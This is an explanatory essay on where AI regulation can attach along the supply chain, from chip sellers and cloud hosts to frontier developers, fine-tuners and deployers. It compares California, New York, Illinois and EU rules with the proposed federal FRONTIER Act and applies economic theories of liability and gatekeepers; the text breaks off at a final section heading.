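# Upstream and Downstream AI Controls: Regulating a Few Frontier Developers or Many Layers of the Supply Chain

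## The AI supply chain and the points where a rule can attach

Governments that want to limit the harm AI can do must decide which companies to regulate. Before anyone uses an AI product, one company has usually sold the chips, another has rented out computers, another has trained the model, and others have adapted and deployed it. A law can place duties on any of them. *Upstream control* places duties on very large training runs and the few companies that carry them out. *Downstream control* places duties on those who distribute, host, modify, deploy or use a model after training. Each kind of actor is a *layer*, and a set of rules that binds several layers at once is a *layered regime*. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about how many layers the rules should cover. The large developers are easy to find, but some of the harm arises long after they release a model.

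*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses news articles, press releases and company blogs to identify links between about 9,700 organisations, and treats the resulting supply chain as a network with loops. Data from users flows back to model developers, and one company may be a supplier in one deal and a customer in the next. OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. Each product still has a path through the network, and following that path shows what each actor along it can see, change or stop. A hypothetical but ordinary example is a medical chatbot that a small firm builds on another company's model and sells to a clinic.

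### Chips and cloud computing

The path begins with a *chip seller*, a company that sells the accelerators AI developers need. Accelerators are chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The seller knows who placed each order and how many units it shipped, and it can refuse a sale. After shipping the chips, it ordinarily learns little about what the buyer runs on them or whether the buyer has passed them on, and it cannot easily take them back.

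In this case the buyer is a *cloud host*, a company that fills data centres with accelerators and rents them out. A host is better placed than a chip seller to monitor customers and intervene, because their work stays on the host's machines for the whole rental. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a host could probably tell a large training job from *inference* (running a finished model to answer requests) and could count the operations a job consumed. It would need only the customer's identity, the bills and basic readings of hardware performance, most of which it already holds. It could not tell what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking inside the customer's code and data. A host can close an account, and hosts do, but it would need the same inspection to block only one dangerous model.

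Authors who want hosts to take on regulatory duties made these judgements of feasibility. They also note that a customer might escape detection by disguising its workload or splitting it among several hosts. The most modest duty they discuss is a *know-your-customer rule*, which requires a seller or host to verify its customers' identities and keep records, much as banks must.

Some products have no cloud host in their supply chain. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes organisations that act as their own host, with AI equipment on their own premises. Some of the largest developers also own their data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to cover developers' use of their own data centres, since a company could otherwise avoid them by not counting itself as a customer.

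### The training run

In this example, the cloud host's customer is a *model developer*. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During a *training run*, the developer's software feeds data through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the target, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. The first and largest stage, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Shorter stages afterwards shape it for particular kinds of work.

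The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it consumes. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines one (in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page) as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the form in which computers store most non-integers. One multiplication is one FLOP. For large language models of a common design, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a shortcut:

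C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the data passes forward through the model, and in about four more operations as the correction passes back. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^25 FLOP.

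That figure matters because legislators have written 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP into law as *compute thresholds*, amounts of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. A second formula in the same guidelines turns them into machines and days:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak which the chips reach in practice. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, the European Commission takes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that chips reach half of it. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, which is some 640 years on one H100 or 23 days on ten thousand. Ten thousand H100s would need nearly eight months for 10^26 FLOP. A hundred H100s would need 23 days for 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission considers typical for a model with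 one billion parameters. Faster chips shorten a run without changing the number of operations it requires.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the largest scale of its day. It knows more about its models than anyone else in the supply chain. It chooses the training data, sees the test results, can train a model to refuse certain requests, and can delay or cancel a release. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, it can also monitor requests and cut off a customer. Some proposals therefore use an *entity-based rule*, which places duties on the company rather than the model once the company's revenue or AI spending passes a set level.

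### Repositories and fine-tuning

If the developer publishes the weights, however, the model becomes an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run, and the developer's control over it largely ends at release. The weights go to a *model repository*, a site for sharing and downloading models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the best-known repository, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models, and cites earlier work that found the dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. A repository can inspect the files on its servers, see which account uploaded them and count the downloads, but it often cannot tell which earlier models a given model was built from.

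The AI Act defines *withdrawal* and *recall* for finished AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market, and recall means getting back or disabling systems that deployers already have. A model repository can do something like withdrawal by taking down a model's page, but it has no equivalent of recall because every earlier download is a complete working copy on someone else's disk. The European Commission treats the company that uploads a model, rather than the site that stores it, as the model's provider.

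The small firm downloads the weights and *fine-tunes* them, meaning it briefly continues the training on its own data, in this case clinical text. This makes it a *downstream developer*. If the text is 100 million tokens long and the firm trains on it three times, the first formula gives about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly a hundred hours on one H100. The original run used about 55,000 times as much compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which is more than 18,000 times what this firm uses.

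A small amount of compute can still change a model's behaviour substantially, and the firm may weaken safeguards the original developer trained into it, intentionally or not. The firm knows its own data and can test the chatbot on medical questions, but it usually does not know what went into the original training or which faults the developer found.

Where the fine-tuning takes place determines who else knows about it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the model's provider also supplies the computers for a fee, and the downstream firm brings data and expertise. Its example is two firms that tune OpenAI models on proprietary legal data. In this arrangement, the provider keeps the weights and can refuse the job. If a firm instead tunes an open-weight model on a rented server, the developer may never learn that the medical version exists,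 and the cloud host sees only a hundred hours of ordinary computing.

### The clinic and the patient

The clinic that buys the chatbot is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to the public. The clinic is also a deployer under the AI Act, which defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority outside personal, non-professional activity. The patient, who types the questions, is the *user* in the plain sense. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model, and calls the clinic a "user" and the patient a "recipient".

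Unlike anyone earlier on the path, a clinic can see who the patients are, what they ask, and whether anyone came to harm after following the advice. It can have a nurse review the answers, limit the chatbot to booking appointments, or switch it off. It cannot inspect the training or repair the model. The patient sees only the answers, and can ignore them, complain, or go elsewhere. But a user who wants help with a crime is the only one on the path who knows what the request is for.

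Reed and colleagues conclude from this division of knowledge that no actor has complete knowledge, and that a regulator who places all the responsibility on one party will hold it liable for things it does not know about or control. Their research received funding from Microsoft, a large supplier of cloud computing and AI, but their conclusion hardly favors Microsoft, since they want suppliers to share duties that now rest mainly on regulated users such as banks.

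*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of how such a gap could do damage in a hospital. One company sells software that transcribes what doctors say, and another sells a model that reads patients' records and estimates their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcription company releases an update that is better overall but worse at a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. Errors enter the records, the sepsis model misjudges some patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis company, which changed nothing. A replacement that reads the same faulty records may do no better. Only the transcription company can repair the fault, and it may not know that it caused one. Because the case is hypothetical, it is not evidence of how often this happens, but each step is plausible, and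 a duty on the sepsis company alone would not have prevented the harm.

### Where a duty sits, and how many layers carry one

The word "upstream" has two conflicting meanings in this debate. Cen and colleagues call an actor upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, so chip sellers and cloud hosts are upstream of model developers. In arguments over regulation, however, "upstream" often means only the frontier developers. People who argue for or against "spreading compliance" along the chain count chip sellers and cloud hosts among the additional layers to regulate, along with repositories and clinics.

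Where in the chain a duty falls and how many layers have duties can vary independently. An export control on chips, on its own, binds one layer at the start of the chain. A rule for employers who screen job applicants with AI also binds one layer, but near the end. This is a *use-based rule*, one that applies because of what a system is for. A law that binds frontier developers and also requires cloud hosts to keep records covers two layers, both early. The AI Act covers the chain from model developers through to deployers.

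The strength of the usual objections to layered regimes depends on which layer is added. Critics warn about the burden on small firms, which is a serious worry if the added layer is everyone who fine-tunes a model, but a much weaker one if it is the companies able to host a frontier training run, which are few and very large. Similarly, evidence that smugglers get chips past export controls is relevant to a duty at the start of the chain, but has little bearing on whether clinics should test their chatbots.

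A cloud host can appear twice on the same path, since the company that rented out machines for the training run may later run the finished chatbot for the clinic. Heim and colleagues propose duties at both points. A duty to check that a customer has reported a large training run supports upstream control, because it verifies compliance with a rule that binds the developer. A duty to refuse to run an unlicensed model is downstream control. Whether a host's duty is upstream or downstream therefore depends on the activity the rule covers.

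### Three tests for any layer

A proposed duty at any layer has to pass three tests. The first two are that the regulator can find the party it wants to bind and can check what that party does. A training run of 10^25 FLOP is hard to hide from the host that rents out the machines, and the developer has to plan its size in advance. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the figure before the run begins and accepts an error of up to 30 percent. A hundred chip-hours of fine-tuning leaves no comparable trace. Some parties are easy to find but hard to check. Frontier developers are well known, but Heim and colleagues point out that what governments know of their work comes largely from the companies' own reports. A licensed clinic is also easy to find, but someone with medical training has to test its chatbot to learn whether it gives sound advice.

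The second consideration is cost, especially who ends up paying it. Any rule imposes some *fixed compliance cost*, which does not shrink with the size of the firm. Someone has to read the law, write the risk assessment and keep the file current, whether the company employs eight people or eight thousand. Regulated firms may also shift the burden to their customers. A developer may raise its prices, and a cloud host may decide that small customers are not worth the paperwork.

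The last test of a rule is which harms it would miss. Requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities may reveal, before release, that a model can help someone make a pathogen, but it will not catch errors in a chatbot that a small firm later fine-tunes on out-of-date dosage tables. Requiring clinics to test what they buy could reveal the wrong dosages, but it would not stop a person who downloads the same weights and runs them at home.

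## What current laws and bills require at each layer

Laws and bills show which layers legislators have been willing to regulate. They are weaker evidence of what works, because most of these laws are too new to have a track record and all of them were shaped by lobbying and compromise. Lawmakers trying to regulate the most capable models have mostly placed duties on the companies that train them, even where an early draft also covered others. The EU AI Act covers companies further down the supply chain, but largely through separate rules that depend on a system's intended use.

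Three American states have laws on frontier developers: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Their main terms and those of the AI Act follow.

| Law | Who must comply | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
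|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | About 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model developers | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or by designation | The duties above, plus model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same | Same |
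| AI Act, high-risk systems | Sellers, importers, distributors and deployers | Use in a listed field such as hiring or credit, or in a product under EU safety law | Sellers: risk management, documentation, conformity check. Deployers: human oversight, monitoring, logs | Same | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for products |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | 10^26 FLOP; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
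| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Similar framework in more detail; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers and their auditors | Largely the same scope as SB 53 | Similar framework and reports, plus a yearly independent audit | Unconfirmed | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 |

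### The state laws

SB 53 has two tiers of requirements. According to Kodama and Chen's guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), the law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. These developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outside experts and protect their model weights. Every three months, these larger developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of their own models.

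California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. The state prescribes the topics the framework must cover, but the company decides how strict to be, so it can reduce its exposure to fines by committing to less. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a 10^26 FLOP model must report incidents but does not face this fine.

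*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the harm threshold in all three state laws at around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A clinic's chatbot that gives one patient the wrong dosage would fall far below it. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as Center Forward (2026) notes. CSIS mistakenly gives its start date as January 2027, which is when the RAISE Act takes effect.

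New York's legislators wrote the RAISE Act to fit the California law. Both take an approach the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "trust but verify," in which developers publish their risk frameworks and report incidents to state officials. An early version of RAISE also covered distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger model, if the compute for distillation cost at least $5 million. The legislature removed that clause and adopted California's test of compute and revenue. The remaining differences are modest. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. It also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations but omits California's whistleblower protections, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation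 to Come*.

Illinois made a yearly independent audit mandatory when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The audit covers whether a company follows its own safety practices. New York's first draft required outside evaluation of models, but the requirement was dropped after industry opposition. California's legislature added a similar duty in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, leaving developers to disclose only whether they had used an outside evaluator. Dunne (2026), at George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, reads the three statutes as an intentionally coordinated set, with common definitions and core duties.

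Because of that coordination, the three legislatures did not reach their similar answers independently. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports the journalist Rebecca Kern's account that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois bills before they passed. CSIS finds the same tendency across the states, where stricter proposals failed and the ones closest to existing company practice became law. The laws are therefore better evidence that large developers can accept these duties than that duties on developers are enough.

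### The layers that legislators dropped

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have regulated model developers, operators of large computing clusters, and the auditors who checked developers' work. It mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of at least $100 million, and models fine-tuned at a cost of at least $10 million. Both developers and cluster operators would have had know-your-customer duties. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut down a model completely, including copies and modified versions, which is close to impossible for an open-weight model.

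Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after strong opposition from industry. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He did not base the veto on the duties for cloud hosts, so the veto is poor evidence that those duties were unworkable. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53, which dropped the provisions on cluster operators, auditors and the shutdown power but kept the focus on large training runs that Newsom had criticised. A draft clause would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but the legislature removed it.

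No later state bill in CSIS's comparison binds a cloud host or chip seller. Michigan's H.B. 4668, still at an early stage, and Illinois' SB 315 bind outside evaluators as well as developers. According to CSIS, European legislators never considered imposing duties on compute providers when negotiating the AI Act, though some wanted strict rules for models.

### The AI Act beyond the largest developers

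The AI Act regulates general-purpose models and high-risk systems in separate chapters, and accounts of its reach differ depending on which chapter they cover. CSIS describes the obligations as falling only on model providers, with light transparency duties for firms that fine-tune models, which is accurate for the chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter on high-risk systems covers sellers and deployers of finished products, whatever the size of the underlying model.

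The European Commission uses about 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a guide to which models count as general-purpose and so fall under the EU AI Act's obligations for models. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its developer takes on heavier duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Most of the largest developers meet these duties through a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance some other way.

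The code is broader than the American laws. It has no minimum of 50 deaths, and it covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Reporting deadlines depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

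A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model usually stays outside these rules because of the one-third test. If the firm does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission's guidelines use a third of a legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The lower figure is about 185 times the compute used by the firm that built the medical chatbot. A firm that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes, including any new training data.

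The test for high-risk systems depends instead on purpose. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it did no training. It must manage risks, document the system and put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the legal requirements. The employer that uses the tool must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee it and keep its logs. This is the most developed layered regime in any of these laws, but its main duties have not started. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and moved their start to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the *National Law Review* reported that month.

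Open-source models are only partly exempt. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and downstream firms, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, so an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP normally has to meet the full set of duties. An open-source system used for hiring is still high-risk. Small firms have no general exemption, but they can file simpler documentation, and their maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is the lower of the two amounts in the table instead of the higher.

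American states mostly exempt firms below a revenue threshold from the heavier duties. Colorado's 2024 law was closer to the European model, with duties for both developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions about people. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, the state replaced it with a law based on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

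### Platforms, repositories and cameras in California

One California law covers model repositories, but it concerns the labelling of AI-generated content. The state's AI Transparency Act of 2024, SB 942, requires companies whose image, audio or video generators have more than a million monthly users to mark the output as AI-generated, partly through machine-readable data hidden in the file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. AB 853, which Newsom signed in October 2025, extended the law to three other kinds of company.

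From January 1, 2027, social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users must detect this hidden data and show users what it reveals about where the content came from. From the same date, sites that offer the weights or source code of generative systems for download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to mark its output. From January 1, 2028, makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices must let users embed similar data in what they record.

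These dates are in the text Newsom signed, but he was already asking the legislature to revise the law before it took effect because of worries about privacy and unintended consequences. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* cites that request as proof that the approach "backfired", though R Street opposes most state regulation of AI and a request for changes is much milder than a repeal. The word "knowingly" also makes the repository's duty fairly narrow. A site has to act when it learns that a model lacks the marking function, but the law gives it little reason to test two million uploads.

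### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would keep the duties on developers but sort them into tiers by size. Each tier would carry all the duties of the tier below it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026.

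| Tier | Test | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register and pay a fee; report on risks from internal use |
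| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

The revenue and spending thresholds are totals for the preceding 36 months, not annual figures, and they include affiliated companies. A company that took in $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years would count as large under this bill but fall far below SB 53's $500 million revenue line. The spending threshold therefore matters more in the middle tier, where it covers well-funded laboratories that have little to sell yet. An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have used the $500 million revenue line (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Oddly, the top tier would exclude a company that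 had spent $30 billion but taken in only $4 billion, even though it might be training the most capable models.

Each violation of the first tier's reporting duties, the framework or the audit rules carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and every day counts as a new violation. Operating without registering costs $10,000 a day. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and leaves startups alone.

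The bill is less clear about firms that fine-tune a frontier model. It counts the compute of the original run plus that of any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a small company that adapts an open-weight model above the threshold inherits the original total and becomes a frontier developer. But the phrase could instead refer to developers building on their own earlier models, so Congress may not intend that result. The bill has no equivalent of the Commission's one-third test to settle the question. At worst, such a firm would have only the lowest tier's duties, but these include publishing a report on each new model.

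### Licensed assessors

The bill separates a yearly audit from a licensed assessor's review. The audit, which applies to large developers, checks whether a company follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. The assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, must judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. To meet the standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This is much harder to judge than whether a company follows its framework, and the bill leaves the methods to the assessors and the regulator.

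A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. An applicant must submit its tests and metrics, its procedure for recommending fixes and its staff's qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must withdraw a licence if the assessor's methods become obsolete, or if models the assessor approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. An assessor can keep its licence by showing that it warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. This gives assessors a reason to speak up even though the developers they assess will also hire them.

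Each report goes to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the assessor in writing how it will fix any weaknesses, and the assessor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted version of the assessment. Later regulations are to specify the circumstances in which a developer must act on the advice.

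An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and violating the order could cost $10 million a day. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding.

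The bill reaches furthest down the supply chain through this emergency power. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also applies to models that others made by modifying the weights, and it binds anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer in the suspended activity. A cloud host that kept serving the model after learning of the order could plausibly be among them.

California considered outside verification before Congress did. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The federal FRONTIER Act would make assessment compulsory for the top tier and give the legal protection to the assessor, so that people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed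 assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Another 2025 California bill, AB 1405, would have required anyone performing an AI audit mandated by state law to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest. It would also have let the public report misconduct. Neither California bill became law that year.

### Who would regulate the other layers

The FRONTIER Act would also divide regulation of the supply chain between the federal government and the states. States could not impose new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks. They could still regulate deployers and users, protect children and enforce general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

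The ban on state rules is broader than the federal duties that would replace those rules. It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold. A company whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have no duties under the federal bill, and no state could require it to publish a catastrophic-risk framework. Only a new act of Congress could then address Newsom's concern about smaller dangerous models, because the Under Secretary may raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

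This part of the bill is already changing. By early September, the bill had not moved beyond referral to two House committees (LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan published an outline of revisions to the July text that would preserve stricter state laws, expand independent verification, and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. She had not released the full text as of November 29 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

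The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their margins at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new majority may prefer to start from Trahan's version. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has outlined a more far-reaching National AI Charter Act, which would regulate the computing layer directly by barring federally chartered companies from owning both computing infrastructure and the AI systems that run on it.

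## Economic reasoning about where to place a duty

Legislators have placed most AI duties on frontier developers, partly because those companies were willing to accept them. Whether the duties belong there is similar to a question lawyers and economists have long studied in cases of accidents, fraud and pollution, where the law has to choose among several parties who could each prevent the same harm. Their reasoning applies only partly to AI, and it supports placing duties on different layers of the supply chain for different harms.

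### The party that can avoid the harm most cheaply

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, look for the legal rules that minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. If bargaining cost nothing and everyone had perfect knowledge, any choice of whom to burden would be efficient, because the parties would pay whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply to do it. Real bargaining is expensive, so the choice matters. For accidents and pollution, they suggest putting the cost on the party that can avoid it most cheaply (the *cheapest cost avoider*). If nobody knows who that is, they suggest putting it on the party that can most easily use the market to get the cheapest cost avoider to act.

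The cheapest cost avoider in the AI supply chain depends on the harm. If a small firm fine-tunes a chatbot on outdated dosage tables, it can prevent the error by replacing them, whereas the original developer would have to inspect every customer's data to find it. A developer can test once, before release, whether its model can explain how to make a pathogen, and thousands of clinics could not sensibly repeat that work. When the cheapest cost avoider is uncertain, the fallback rule favours placing the duty on large companies with many contracts. A developer that sells access to its model can write safety terms into every agreement and charge more for risky uses, while a patient has nobody to bargain with. The developer of an open-weight model has much less leverage, since it may not know who its users are.

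Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, a Spanish translation of their article on strict liability, add that the right party must be able both to weigh the costs and to act on the result. When one party knows more and another has more power to act, Calabresi and Hirschoff would compare the advantages of each. In the hypothetical hospital with the faulty transcription software, doctors and nurses may notice the misheard terms, but only the software company can repair them. Requiring hospitals to report errors to their suppliers would inform the company that can fix them, and would cost far less than making hospitals answer for software they cannot change.

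A badly placed burden can also waste money without causing accidents. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine an injurer who could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and a victim who could prevent it for $50. If the law denies damages to careless victims, the injurer may leave the precaution to the victim, so prevention costs $45 more than necessary. A developer causes the same kind of waste many times over if it could correct a fault once but leaves every customer to work around it.

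Courts usually identify the cheapest avoider after the harm has occurred, which does not help parties who could not tell beforehand who it was. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, study accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone when neither knows the other's costs. In a simplified example with invented figures, a $100,000 harm will occur unless either a developer or a downstream firm acts, and a court will make the cheaper avoider pay for it. The developer's precaution would cost $55,000, which the firm knows. The firm's would cost either $20,000 or $60,000, with equal probability, and the developer does not know which. If the developer does nothing, it expects to pay $100,000 half the time, or $50,000 on average. That is less than the cost of its precaution, so it does nothing. If the firm's cost is $60,000, the firm also does nothing, because it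 expects the court to blame the developer. The harm then occurs, although the developer could have prevented it for $55,000.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa conclude that regulatory fines for breaking a rule of conduct work better than lawsuits after an accident, because each party faces its own penalty whether or not an accident follows. However, they assume an ideal regulator and set aside problems such as capture by the regulated industry.

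Their result also covers only harms that one party's care is enough to prevent. Preventing many AI harms takes care from more than one party. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests achieves little if a downstream firm removes that training, and a careful downstream firm may be unable to make up for safety work that the developer never did. When precautions depend on each other, looking for a single cheapest avoider is a mistake, and moderate duties at two layers may cost less than a strict duty at one.

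### Gatekeepers

Sometimes the party that could stop a harm has no part in causing it. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) defines *gatekeeper liability* as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. Accountants and lawyers who could refuse to work on a client's fraud are standard examples. In the AI supply chain, the candidates are cloud hosts, model repositories and developers that let customers fine-tune models on their servers.

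Making a gatekeeper liable is worthwhile only under fairly demanding conditions. Penalties on wrongdoers must be inadequate, and the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to turn them away. Wrongdoers must also need the gatekeeper and be unable to switch to a less careful one. The gatekeeper must be able to recognise misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Cloud hosts meet these conditions reasonably well for frontier training runs, which few companies can host and which show up in billing records, unless the developer owns its data centres. The case is weak for a hundred chip-hours of fine-tuning, because almost any host will do. A repository holds the files, but a user whose model it removes can upload the model elsewhere. A developer that keeps its weights private can cut off a customer completely, although the customer may then switch to an open-weight model that is nearly as good.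 Clinics fail the first condition because a regulator can find a licensed clinic and fine it directly, and so has less need of a gatekeeper.

Gadinis and Mangels proposed that gatekeepers should have to report suspicious clients to regulators, as anti-money-laundering rules require, but not have to stop them. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) notes that their scheme would add to existing gatekeeper liability without replacing it. Know-your-customer rules for cloud hosts could work the same way. A mistaken report harms an innocent customer much less than a closed account does, so hosts could report on weaker evidence. However, a regulator must read the reports, and hosts afraid of penalties have a strong incentive to send too many.

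Large companies can also police smaller ones by contract. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes rules under which firms must reserve the right to inspect the third parties they deal with, and must pressure or punish those that break the law. He sees this as promising for regulators with few resources, but warns that a poor design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". That is a serious concern in AI, where a developer may sell products that compete with those of the downstream firms it polices. A developer could cut off a rival and call it a safety decision, and the rival might have no way to appeal.

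### Taxing fuel or taxing emissions

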